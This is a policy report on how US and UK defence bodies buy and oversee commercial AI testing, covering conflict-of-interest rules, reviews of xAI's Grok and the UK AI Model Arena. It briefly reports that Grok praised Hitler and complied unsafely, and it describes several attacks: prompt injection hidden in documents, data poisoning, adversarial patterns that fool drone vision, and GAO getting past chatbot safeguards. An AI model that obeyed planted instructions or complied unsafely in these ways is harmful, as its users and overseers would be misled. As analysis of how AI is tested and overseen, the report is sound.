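The formal rewrite began on June 23, 2026, with proposed rules for 20 parts, including Part 3. Hogan Lovells' *FAR council releases multiple RFO proposed rules* (2026) reports that the new Part 3 would keep the rules on employees' personal conflicts, but the article's summary does not mention organizational conflicts. On July 20, four senators from both parties (Peters, Grassley and colleagues, 2026) complained that the 2022 act had still not been implemented two years after its deadline and asked for a timetable.

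A second batch followed on September 18. It includes Part 9, so its final version will affect whether subpart 9.5 stays, changes or moves. Comments closed on October 19. The law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* reports that the proposals give no date for final rules. A third batch was due by the end of 2026. *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), also from Wiley, notes that the rewrite has sometimes absorbed other pending rules, so the conflict proposal could still take effect as part of it. For now, testing vendors work under the old rules, usually in the interim version.

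### How the form of purchase changes the rules

The January 2025 proposal would exempt commercial products, meaning goods of a kind sold to the general public. Commercial services would not be exempt, according to Steptoe's *FAR Council Issues Proposed OCI FAR Rule* and Morrison & Foerster's *Better Late Than Never* (2025). A license for an off-the-shelf scanner would normally be a product, while six weeks of attacks on a chatbot by a vendor's team would be a service. A cloud subscription to an attack simulator is harder to classify, and the exemption would give its vendor a reason to call it a product.

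The exemption makes sense for most goods, such as laptops, which work the same way for every buyer and don't give advice. A scanner's warning is much closer to advice, because the vendor decides which files to flag and changes the rules with each update. If a developer owned the scanner's vendor, the vendor would have the same incentive to be lenient with that developer's files whether the office bought a license or hired the vendor's staff.

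Purchases below a threshold, which has been $350,000 for most contracts since October 2025, would also be exempt. According to Steptoe, the officials who write the FAR could still apply the rules to a small contract likely to lead to a larger one. That option would be useful for AI testing, where a cheap trial often comes before a big order.

The proposed disclosure and mitigation clauses would also leave a gap for resale, because they would not extend to subcontracts for commercial products or services. If Leidos resold Protect AI's tools to an agency under a covered contract, Leidos would have to disclose its own conflicts, but the clauses would not automatically bind Protect AI. The agency could ask both companies to accept the same terms.

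Other transaction agreements, such as Scale AI's $500 million agreement with the Pentagon, lie outside the FAR, so neither subpart 9.5 nor its replacement applies to them. An agency can write conflict-of-interest terms into any such agreement, but it has to come up with them itself. The law does extend some procurement ethics rules to prototype agreements, mainly to protect bid information and restrict job talks between officials and bidders.

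| How the office gets the test | Subpart 9.5 | January 2025 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner license, bought as a commercial product | Applies | Exempt |
| Red-team engagement, bought as a commercial service | Applies | Applies above the threshold |
| Commercial tool or service from a subcontractor | Depends on the main contract | Required clauses do not extend to the subcontractor |
| Other transaction agreement | Does not apply | Would not apply |
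| Free download that government staff run themselves | Does not apply, as there is no contract | Would not apply |

The reform would therefore be weaker for scanner licenses than the rules it replaces in subpart 9.5, which are not limited to any particular kind of purchase.

The proposal would also let contracting officers accept some of the risk of impaired objectivity without a formal waiver. An officer would have to find that the risk is manageable and that the expected benefit outweighs it. The officer should normally combine acceptance with other methods, particularly mitigation. Agencies could require a more senior official to approve the decision. The option would not cover the other two kinds of conflict, which are unfair to competing bidders.

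This distinction is sensible for a consultant's report on office furniture, where bad advice costs the government money, but bad advice in AI testing may harm soldiers or patients. The officer making the decision may also be under pressure to deploy a model within 30 days, so the benefit of a quick test is obvious while the harm from a missed flaw is uncertain. An agency could reasonably require senior approval whenever a test result will decide whether a system goes into use.

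### Stricter rules for major weapons

A separate statute bars some companies from testing altogether. Section 4171 of title 10 of the US Code, formerly section 2399, governs operational testing and has three rules on impartiality:

- In a major defense acquisition program, employees of the system's contractor may not help conduct the operational test that comes before full production. The exception is for people in roles the contractor's staff will also have in combat, such as maintenance.
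- The director of operational testing may not hire a company to advise on testing a system that the company helped develop, produce or test. The director can waive this in writing if there are enough safeguards, and the department's inspector general reviews the waivers.
- A contractor that helped develop, produce or test a system may not help set the criteria for collecting data, assessing performance or evaluating results in its operational test. This ban does not cover a company whose only role was testing for the government.

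Major programs are those with hundreds of millions of dollars in development costs or billions in purchases, plus any that the director designates. A new missile with an AI seeker could qualify, but a chatbot subscription almost certainly would not. The second and third rules refer to any "system", but they concern only operational testing or the director's own advisers. None of the three rules would stop a program office from hiring a developer's subsidiary to red-team a model during development.

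The third rule may matter most for AI. A company that labeled training images for the missile's builder might not be "the contractor" for the missile under the first rule. But it probably helped develop the system, so it should have no part in deciding what counts as a successful identification. A red-teaming specialist that only tested the seeker for the government is exempt and could help set those criteria. It would probably lose that exemption if it also supplied a guardrail or filter that became part of the missile.

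The Pentagon's supplement to the FAR adds a rule for major programs, based on a 2009 weapons reform law. A company that provides systems engineering and technical assistance on a program generally may not also develop or build the weapon as a contractor or major subcontractor. Red-teaming that includes advice on the system's design might count as this assistance, but a scanner license probably wouldn't. The department is also revising its supplement during the overhaul, so an office should check which version applies.

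### What a protester has to prove

Most disputes over these rules arise when a losing bidder protests to GAO. To get the award overturned, the bidder needs what GAO calls "hard facts" showing that a conflict exists or could exist. It does not have to prove that anyone gave biased advice, which would usually be impossible before the work has begun. GAO generally accepts a contracting officer's judgment if it is reasonable and based on a real investigation.

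A 2004 protest by PURVIS Systems resembles the situation of an AI tester. The Navy had chosen a company to help evaluate undersea warfare systems, which might include systems made by that company or its competitors. GAO upheld the protest because the Navy had not reasonably considered this conflict of interest. The key facts were what the company made and what it would evaluate under the contract.

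Alion Science and Technology's protests show how an agency can correct such a mistake. The Defense Information Systems Agency had hired ITT to advise on military use of the radio spectrum, although ITT also made equipment that used the spectrum. GAO upheld Alion's protest in January 2006 because the agency had not adequately examined the conflict. The agency then reviewed the conflict in detail and approved a plan to give the affected work to subcontractors separated from ITT by a firewall. The firewall helped here because a different company was making the judgments. GAO rejected Alion's second protest that September.

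A company that lost an AI testing contract to Promptfoo could easily prove that OpenAI owned Promptfoo. The company would also have to show that the work included judging models made by OpenAI or its rivals, which might be difficult if the contract left the choice of models for later orders. If the agency used an other transaction agreement, GAO would generally consider only whether the agency could legally use one. If nobody else wanted the contract, there might be no one entitled to protest.

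### Four testers with something to gain

Suppose the Pentagon hires Promptfoo's staff to compare OpenAI's model with two others before choosing one. This is a clear case of impaired objectivity, and if OpenAI is also bidding to supply the model, the FAR's section on evaluation services applies directly. The best remedy is to hire someone else. But if the Pentagon had signed the testing contract in February 2026, the conflict would have arisen only with the purchase in March. The proposed rule would require the vendor to report the change promptly and warn that the contract might end. Current law has no standard clause for this, so the Pentagon would depend on the terms it had negotiated.

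A tester that also supplied the model's training data, as Scale AI often does, can have all three kinds of conflict. It has a reason to approve a model that its labels helped produce. If it writes the test that decides which model the office buys, it may favor models trained on its data. If the office gave it secret examples of enemy vehicles for the test, it could use what it learned in a bid for the next labeling contract. A firewall could keep that information from the employees who write the bid, but only a second tester could offset the company's interest in a good score.

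Microsoft is an investor in HiddenLayer and one of its customers, though these ties are weaker than ownership. Microsoft's venture fund, M12, co-led a $50 million investment in HiddenLayer in September 2023, and Microsoft uses HiddenLayer's scanner. If the Air Force asked HiddenLayer to test a Microsoft model, HiddenLayer would be judging the product of an investor and important business partner.

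The investment may matter less than the business relationship. Any gain M12 made from HiddenLayer would be tiny for a company of Microsoft's size, so Microsoft has little financial reason to press for a favorable report. HiddenLayer has more to lose, because Microsoft's use of its scanner is probably one of its best references. A minority stake would not normally make Microsoft an affiliate, which usually requires control, but the proposed definition also covers a contractor's own financial interests and incentives. The Air Force should therefore ask about customers as well as shareholders, and the proposed disclosure form would let an officer name the relationships of concern. Disclosure would probably be enough for a scan of a model file, because another scanner can check the result, but the Air Force should get a second opinion on whether a Microsoft model is safe to deploy.

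These ties also give Microsoft a reason to want HiddenLayer's scanner to work, since a malicious file in its cloud catalog would embarrass the company. A customer that depends on accurate results is a better sign of quality than an investor that only wants growth. But Microsoft's interest in catching other people's malicious files doesn't give it a reason to publicize flaws in its own models.

A tester that also sells the fix for what it finds has the opposite incentive. Suppose a vendor charges $50,000 for a test and $400,000 for guardrails. If an alarming report raises the chance of selling the guardrails from 30 to 50 percent, it adds $80,000 to the vendor's expected revenue, more than the fee for the test. The vendor can make a report more alarming without inventing flaws, by choosing whichever way of counting gives the highest attack success rate or by describing a minor problem as critical.

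After a vendor sells guardrails for a chatbot, it now has a reason to find fewer flaws. When it tests the chatbot again, as Dynamo AI may do under its Army contract, each successful attack suggests that its own guardrails failed.

An office could bar the tester from selling the fix for a year, which would remove the incentive but might exclude the company that best understands the flaws. It could instead require the tester to hand over every successful attack in a form others can repeat, invite competing bids for the guardrails, and give the second test to a different firm. Competing bids could also save money if another company's guardrails stop the same attacks for less.

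### Firewalls or separate companies

Vendors can argue that disclosure and mitigation are enough because the market is small. Few companies can attack a language model competently, fewer have staff with security clearances, and many of those have a developer as an owner, investor or customer. A strict ban on such ties would bar HiddenLayer from testing Microsoft and IBM models, and Scale AI from testing models built by the developers it supplies. The Pentagon might then get no test, or a test from a company that doesn't know how the latest attacks work. Developers' money also helps pay for tools that everyone can use, such as Promptfoo's free version.

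The argument for structural separation, in which the tester has no financial tie to the developer, is that plans and disclosures leave the financial incentive in place. An office that knows about a conflict still can't tell how much to discount the result. The market is also small partly because of policy. If the Pentagon reserved some testing work for independent firms, more of them could afford clearances and trained staff. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required separation in accounting. It bars firms from providing certain services, including financial system design, to companies they audit, even though four firms audit most large US companies.

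The stronger argument is that the right rule depends on how the office will use the result. The office can check a conflicted vendor's report of a working jailbreak in a few minutes by trying it, but if the vendor reports finding nothing, the office would need another test to learn whether the vendor had looked hard enough. Disclosing the conflict is therefore enough when the office wants a list of flaws to fix, and a company that knows the model well may find more of them. When a clean result will decide whether a model goes into use, or which of several models the Pentagon buys, a company with no stake in the answer should run the test.

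The department could apply this distinction without waiting for the new FAR. A contract or other transaction agreement could require the vendor to name every developer that owns, funds or pays it and to report any change within ten days. It could also let the office end the work if a developer buys the vendor. An office using free software could keep a copy of the version it has checked, review later changes before adopting them, and take some of its test attacks from a source that no developer controls.

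## Who tests frontier models for national-security use: the case of Grok

On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to GenAI.mil, its site for commercial AI models. By then, staff at three government bodies had reportedly raised concerns about Grok, but none of the bodies has published its findings. Grok is an example of how little outsiders can learn about who tests a frontier model before the military uses it, and what they test for.

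### The reviews of Grok

xAI has been part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, since February 2026. The table separates what officials have announced from what only unnamed people have described.

| Date | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The National Security Agency (NSA) reviews language models and finds particular concerns with Grok | Unnamed people |
| Before January 2025 | CDAO declines to use Grok | Unnamed people |
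| July 2025 | CDAO awards xAI a contract worth up to $200 million | Official announcement |
| September 2025 | The General Services Administration (GSA) signs a deal for Grok after testing it | Official announcement of the deal; an unnamed official on the tests |
| By February 2026 | A GSA team circulates a critical report | Unnamed people, with a quotation from the report |
| February 2026 | The Pentagon agrees with xAI on classified use | Unnamed defense official |
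| May 1, 2026 | The Pentagon clears SpaceX's AI for classified networks | Official announcement |
| August 31, 2026 | Grok joins GenAI.mil | Official announcement |

Most of the critical evidence comes from one article, The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026). People familiar with the NSA review said the agency had found security concerns in Grok that it did not find in other models, including Anthropic's Claude. This discouraged some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and helps protect classified systems, so its opinion matters. But the review is classified, and the concerns could relate to Grok's answers, its handling of users' data or xAI's own security. The review was also 21 months old when Grok reached GenAI.mil, and xAI had released Grok 3 and Grok 4 by then.

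CDAO turned Grok down during the Biden administration, according to the same article. Its sources said Grok had weak guardrails, its training data was hard to trace, and xAI had done too little red-teaming of it. In July 2025 the office nevertheless gave contracts to xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). It is not public whether xAI had fixed the earlier problems by then.

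GSA, which buys for civilian agencies, reached two conclusions about Grok that seem to conflict. In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler after a change to its instructions. An official said in FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* that GSA's AI safety team tried to reproduce the problem in Grok 3 and Grok 4, and that the agency then decided Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines. GSA offered the model to agencies for 42 cents. A later GSA report concluded that Grok's failures "reflect a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations".

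Both conclusions could be right. "Unguarded" presumably means without extra guardrails, so the later report may describe the model alone, while the earlier decision may apply to the model as used under GSA's rules. An office buying Grok needs to know which of the two it is getting. Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, said on the record that the agency had followed its established procedures. But in February 2026 Grok was still missing from USAi, the site where federal staff try out models, although the site displayed xAI's logo.

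People who had reviewed Grok reportedly said it was more susceptible than other models to data poisoning, but this finding is hard to interpret. Measuring this susceptibility normally requires training the model on corrupted data, which only xAI could easily do with its current models. The reviewers may have meant that Grok repeats false material it finds while searching the web, which is a separate weakness that needs a different fix.

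Matthew Johnson, the Pentagon's head of responsible AI, left in February 2026. His team had circulated memos about Grok's safety. Unnamed people said he left partly because safety had become an afterthought. When the newspaper contacted him, Johnson pointed to a post in which he praised his team for coping with "impossible situations".

### The agreement for classified use

Axios first reported the February agreement, citing an unnamed defense official, according to Particle News' *Warren Demands Details on Reported Pentagon Deal*. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's condition that the military could use xAI's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused because it wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons.

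Senator Elizabeth Warren had already written to Hegseth about Grok in September 2025 (MeriTalk, *Sen. Warren Questions Pentagon's Use of Musk's Grok AI*). She wrote again on March 15, 2026, asking for a copy of the new agreement and an account of how the department had dealt with the concerns of NSA, GSA and Johnson. The last of her ten questions was whether the department had put Grok through any test and evaluation (Office of Senator Warren, 2026).

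No reply to the Grok letter appears to be public. In a July letter, Warren (2026) complained of the department's "continued refusal" to give Congress or the public answers about its AI contracts. That complaint refers to a letter she sent on March 23, not the Grok letter, so the department may have answered the Grok questions privately.

On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including xAI's owner, SpaceX, to deploy AI on secret and more highly classified networks. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) lists the others as OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection, and reports that some of the eight were still settling their contracts. According to Warren, Reflection had not yet released any model to the public, so outside researchers had none to test. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs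 deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that SpaceX's and OpenAI's tools were already in use for some military purposes, so Grok may have had military users before any official announcement.

The version of Grok on GenAI.mil, which the Department of War calls Starshield AI's Grok for Government, is for unclassified work. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, reported that Grok and ChatGPT had both cleared impact level 5. That rating concerns data security and does not measure how often Grok gets an answer wrong or how easily a hostile document could redirect it.

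### Who tests what

Apart from GSA, four kinds of tester might examine a model like Grok before or after the military adopts it.

| Tester | Legal basis | Access | Subject of the test | Publication | Power to block a purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own policies and contracts | Complete | Whatever it chooses | Its own choice | Can refuse to sell |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | National-security risks and capabilities | Some reports; reportedly paused in June 2026 | None |
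| NSA | Executive Order 14409 | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model, if the developer agrees | Hacking ability | None | None formally; reportedly some in practice |
| CDAO and the armed services | Department rules and a June 2026 presidential memorandum | The version supplied to the military | Particular uses | None known for Grok | Yes, as buyers |

CAISI, the Commerce Department's evaluation center, has agreements with five developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced those with xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft on May 5, 2026, four days after the Pentagon cleared SpaceX for classified networks. CAISI first signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since updated the terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations,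 including some of unreleased models. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and experts from other agencies can take part. It is not public whether Grok was among the models tested.

CAISI's position has weakened since the spring. The White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. The Commerce Department then took details of the three new agreements off its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In June, according to unnamed sources in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd took the claim seriously enough to ask the White House, in a June 30 letter, to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd,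 2026).

The new order was Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2. It gives NSA the central role. NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which may include operators of critical infrastructure. The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, so developers can stay out, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps in coverage if major developers do.

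Officials have kept the details secret. The White House said on August 3 that it had finished the framework but did not release the document, the measures or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). Later that month, NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). A nonprofit that sued for the records received 132 pages in September, with almost all the useful text blacked out (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Around the start of November, the administration declined to hand over the key documents despite an agreement in the lawsuit (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

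The program may also be less voluntary than it looks. VandeHei (2026) reported on December 6, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several". He names no source for this, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. So the government can stop a model when it wants to. Neither account suggests that it has ever done so because a model was bad at military work.

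### Dangerous models and unsuitable ones

NSA and CAISI mainly examine what harm malicious users could do with a model. A military office also needs to know whether the model does a particular job well, and a good result on one question doesn't predict the result on the other.

Suppose an air base uses a chatbot to summarize 2,000 maintenance reports a day, each describing one serious fault, and the chatbot leaves out the fault 1 percent of the time. Mechanics who read only the summaries would miss 20 faults a day. The government would have no reason under the program to look at the chatbot further if it were poor at hacking, because it would fall below NSA's threshold. If it were very good at hacking, the government might study it for 30 days, but the chatbot could still leave out the same 20 faults.

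The two kinds of test may not involve the same version of a model. Developers often give CAISI models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see everything the model can do. This is the right way to measure danger, but evaluators learn little from it about how well the guardrails work in the product soldiers use. Grok for Government may also have instructions and filters that the public version lacks.

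People familiar with official discussions told The Wall Street Journal that Grok was good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games. Grok's readiness to comply, which worried GSA, may be part of the reason, but it would be a serious weakness in a system that reads emails from strangers.

The air base could test the models on its own task fairly cheaply. It could take 500 old reports whose faults mechanics have already confirmed, run them through Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini, and count the faults each model leaves out. If Grok left out 15 and Gemini 5, chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, and the base would have a good reason to choose Gemini. It could also hide instructions in some of the reports and check which models follow them.

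In her July letter, Warren asked how the department decides which model to use for a given task and what internal tests compare the models' accuracy. No answer is public. When the Pentagon announced the May agreements, it cited usage as evidence of success, saying that more than 1.3 million people had entered tens of millions of prompts on GenAI.mil in five months. High usage is weak evidence of accuracy, because a user who never checks a summary against the original will not notice an omission.

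The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, requires national security agencies to ensure that AI suits its intended use and to carry out "rigorous" testing. It also gave the NSA (acting for the defense secretary) and the director of national intelligence 120 days to submit standard test methods for review. That deadline passed on October 3, and no methods appear to be public, though the memorandum allows for classified ones.

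In practice, the work falls to CDAO and the armed services. They are not in a strong position to do it because of the gap in the 2024 test manual and CDAO's shortage of responsible-AI staff. Some units may well test chatbots for their own purposes without publishing anything, but no public record shows that anyone has tested Grok for a specific military task.

Civilian test data could help a little. In July, NIST introduced a platform that will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). A high grade for general summarizing might help the air base narrow its choice, but the base would still need to try the models on its own reports.

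### Where commercial testers enter

Nothing published connects a commercial testing company to the NSA, GSA or CDAO reviews of Grok. xAI may have hired outside red-teamers, as other developers do, but if so, their names are not public.

The clearest link between a vendor and CAISI is DualChem, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed with the center. The nearest equivalent at the Pentagon is Scale's 2024 test framework. Mystic Depot could let another company help build the test software.

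Vendors are already using the new policies in their marketing. The June memorandum directs defense and intelligence leaders to form partnerships with willing companies to protect American AI, possibly including joint red-team exercises. Thirteen days after Trump signed it, HiddenLayer published *NSPM-11 Elevates AI Security from Best Practice to National Security Requirement* (Bluhm, 2026). The memorandum does require security measures and testing, as the title implies, but it does not require agencies to buy them from a vendor. HiddenLayer's article is not evidence that the company has been given a role under the memorandum.

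The executive order does not define who qualifies as a "trusted partner," but security companies might, and they could then add attacks to their libraries before a model's release. Tests for particular military tasks look like a better opportunity for these companies because no other outside body is known to be doing them. A vendor with no ties to SpaceX, Google or OpenAI could run the air base's comparison in a few days, although on a classified network it would first need clearances and authorization for its tools.

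### Speed, trust in developers and outside assessment

The Pentagon's main argument for moving quickly is that its rivals are doing so. An unnamed official told Vincent that the department was "moving at wartime speed" to deploy tools faster than adversaries can adapt. The June memorandum calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay". Slow testing does leave staff with older models. If a test took six months and a developer released a new model every three months, staff would always be about two versions behind.

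Officials also argue that using several suppliers makes the military safer. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said after the dispute with Anthropic that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". With three chatbots on GenAI.mil, an office can switch if one fails. But it has to notice the failure first, so the chatbots still need to be tested.

The best argument for leaving much of the testing to developers is that they have the most access. They hold the weights and the training data, can test a model while building it, and can fix the flaws they find. A contract could also make them accountable for the results, but the terms of the May agreements are not public. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, asks whether a developer would still be liable for harm if its safety claims were false but the government had approved the model.

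Grok complicates this argument because xAI's own red-teaming was reportedly one of its weak points. GAO got past the safeguards of four leading chatbots, which suggests that the problem extends beyond xAI.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems. After the July 2025 contracts, she said that such assessments normally take far longer than the department had allowed and that the four companies' models would probably not meet the usual standards for critical military work. She accepted that some experiments and research projects might not need independent assessment. This exception covers much of what people do on GenAI.mil, such as drafting travel forms, where a mistake does little harm and a person can correct it. It does not cover choosing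 targets or summarizing intelligence for a commander, and the Pentagon has cleared the same companies for the networks used for that work.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under the executive order NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch its errors. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors while the government keeps the final decision. The centers' contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money. They already have secure buildings and cleared staff, which would limit the delay. Another proposed assessor is part of the Institute for Defense Analyses. Hegseth ended the institute's support for the operational test office in 2025.

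This would deal with the conflict of interest better than hiring a vendor that a developer owns or buys from. But the centers depend on the Pentagon for much of their work, and the Pentagon wants models quickly. The proposal also concerns the order's test of hacking ability, so the assessors would not examine the air base's summaries unless the government widened their task.

Any assessment also goes out of date when the developer changes the model. Khlaaf pointed to Grok's praise of Hitler as proof that a company can alter a chatbot's behavior just by editing its instructions. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An office could use such a contract clause to repeat its tests before each change takes effect. It is not public whether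 SpaceX's agreement contains one.

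## Commercial AI testing firms in British and other allied defense

The British Ministry of Defence also pays private companies to attack and check AI, though the contracts it has published are much smaller than the Pentagon's. The best-documented of these companies is Advai, a small London firm. Its slogan is "We don't make AI - we break it", according to *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a case study by the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds new technology for the ministry.

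### Who gets paid, and for what

DASA began funding Advai in 2020 to develop attacks on vision and language models. A notice on Contracts Finder (2023), a government website, lists one signed contract, worth £314,434, that ran from January 24 to December 30, 2023.

Advai also worked with Dstl, the ministry's research laboratory, on printed patterns that can make a drone's vision model mistake a van for a tree or miss it. Advai's chief executive, David Sully, told DASA that the company could design the patterns without access to the model's inner workings and make them look like existing patterns, so that people would be less likely to notice them. DASA gives no success rates, distances or weather conditions, and it has an interest in showing that its money was well spent.

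The Ministry of Defence signed a larger set of contracts on December 16, 2025, to support the Defence AI Centre, its central AI office. The ministry's *AI Technical & Data Science Support* (2025) puts the total at £17.5 million for five areas of work, without a breakdown. The consultancy Deloitte won the contract for AI assurance, the British term for checking that a system is safe, legal and does what its supplier promises. Advai, the firm known for breaking AI, won data science instead. Deloitte may write procedures rather than attack models, or may hire a specialist for the attacks.

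The notice gives price as the only award criterion, which would be a poor way to choose a tester. But its reference number for an earlier notice looks like a dummy, so an official may have filled in the form carelessly.

Two large defense contractors do related work. QinetiQ runs equipment tests at 16 ministry sites under a long-term agreement, and has used those sites to fly a piloted aircraft together with an autonomous one. Leonardo, an Italian company, won a three-year contract to manage simulated cyberattacks on the armed forces' systems, according to its *Hackers, Spies and Saboteurs* (2025). Neither arrangement is known to include attacks on AI models.

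Mindgard, which grew out of Lancaster University in 2022 and sells automated red-teaming, is closer to the American specialists. It raised $30 million in August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mindgard raises $30M to handle security for AI models and applications* (2026). IT Brief UK's list of sectors where Mindgard has been growing includes banking, pharmaceuticals and gaming, but not defense. No contract between Mindgard and the ministry or Dstl appears to be public.

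| Company | Arrangement | Date | Value | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advai | Signed contract | January to December 2023 | £314,434 | Research for DASA |
| Advai | Signed contract | December 2025 | Part of £17.5 million | Data science |
| Deloitte | Signed contract | December 2025 | Part of £17.5 million | AI assurance |
| Advai | Announced partnership | November 2025 | Not known | Platform for comparing models |
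| QinetiQ | Long-term agreement | 2025 | £1.5 billion | Equipment testing of all kinds |
| Leonardo | Signed contract | June 2025 | Not known | Managing simulated cyberattacks |

### The rule that creates the demand

Much of the demand comes from JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*. It applies to all defense projects that include AI, from weapons to personnel software. It uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones.

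Project teams must analyze how an adversary could interfere with the AI, for instance by poisoning its data or feeding it misleading inputs. They must also show that it behaves safely in conditions it was not designed for and document where all the training and test data came from. If the ministry's own staff lack the skills, teams must bring in outside organizations, which should also help the staff learn. Because the ministry is short of AI experts, this rule practically guarantees work for companies.

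The directive is less clear about how much testing is enough. The effort has to match the risk, but a team could arguably meet the rule on adversaries with a written analysis, without attacking the model. The military's aviation regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (2025), has the same difficulty and told aircraft programs that it could not yet prescribe how to resolve some of the differences between AI and ordinary software. A vendor selling to the ministry therefore has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a thorough test.

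Suppliers may provide much of the evidence. The ministry must require them to demonstrate their competence, and its own teams may have to fill any gaps. The lawyer Tom Whittaker describes in *AI and Defence* the templates that the Defence AI Centre has since published for this evidence. A "model card" records a model's purpose, performance and risks, while a "system card" covers the larger system around it. Templates make evidence easier to compare, but a supplier can fill one in with flattering results.

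JSP 936 requires teams to keep separate data for training, testing and verification, with the verification data for a separate team that checks the model independently. The Pentagon has a similar rule on separate test sets. But as written, the separate team could work for the same supplier. For large or ethically risky projects, the directive recommends but does not require an independent ethics check.

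As another check, projects with the most serious ethical risks need approval from the ministry's second most senior civil servant or, in exceptional cases, from ministers. These approvers have no stake in a vendor's sales, but they have to rely on evidence that others produce.

The ministry calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" and allows teams that can't yet comply to plan how they will, so its wording is a poor guide to how much testing happens.

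### The AI Model Arena

Advai's largest known testing role is in the AI Model Arena, a platform that runs the same tests on competing suppliers' models before the ministry decides which to pursue. The Defence AI Centre's *Launching the AI Model Arena* announced it in November 2025 as a joint project with Advai and the government's National Security Strategic Investment Fund. The platform went live in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

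The most detailed account of the method comes from Advai itself. As described by Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, an assessment runs roughly like this:

1. The ministry picks a task, such as detecting objects or retrieving information, and Advai helps it design the tests.
2. Suppliers submit trained models through a common software interface.
3. Every model goes through identical tests under normal conditions, under unusual ones, and under attack.
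4. The scores appear on a live leaderboard, along with details of how each model fails.

The ministry gives suppliers feedback and eliminates some at each stage. One recent challenge concerned AI for swarming. Its notice on Find a Tender, the main British procurement website, invited suppliers to a briefing on September 9, 2026, about the first dataset and how the ministry would judge the models. Suppliers that do well then develop their models with the ministry.

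No scores appear to be public from the Arena or from an earlier trial in which the Royal Navy and Advai compared several suppliers' models. Fawcett writes that the Arena can evaluate up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot project in half the time and for less money. The claim is plausible for software that runs the same tests on every model, but it doesn't show whether those tests find important flaws.

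Identical tests are better than demonstrations that each supplier designs for itself, but a contest with many entrants can produce a lucky winner. Suppose 100 models all detect 80 percent of vehicles in the long run, and the Arena tests each on 200 images. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the top score will typically be about 87 percent, even though the winner is no better than the rest. With 2,000 images, it would be about 82 percent. The ministry could avoid being misled by retesting the finalists on new images.

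Suppliers can also use the feedback to adjust their models to the test. Fawcett argues that the Arena avoids this by using realistic scenarios in changing conditions, but that will work only if later rounds use scenarios the suppliers have not seen.

The Defence AI Centre's announcement is inconsistent about how much other testing the Arena can replace. The Centre promises "the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time, but also describes the Arena as a step before more comprehensive pre-deployment testing. The second description is more realistic, because tests on recorded data can't replace a trial with the real equipment.

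### The government's own testers

*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) compares the ministry with other security bodies, drawing partly on 15 interviews with officials and companies. The intelligence agencies do most of their own checking and buy outside tools only for specialist tasks. They adopted AI early, when there were few testing companies to hire. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, released some of its software for free, including Bailo, which keeps a record of each model and guides it through a technical review and a policy review.

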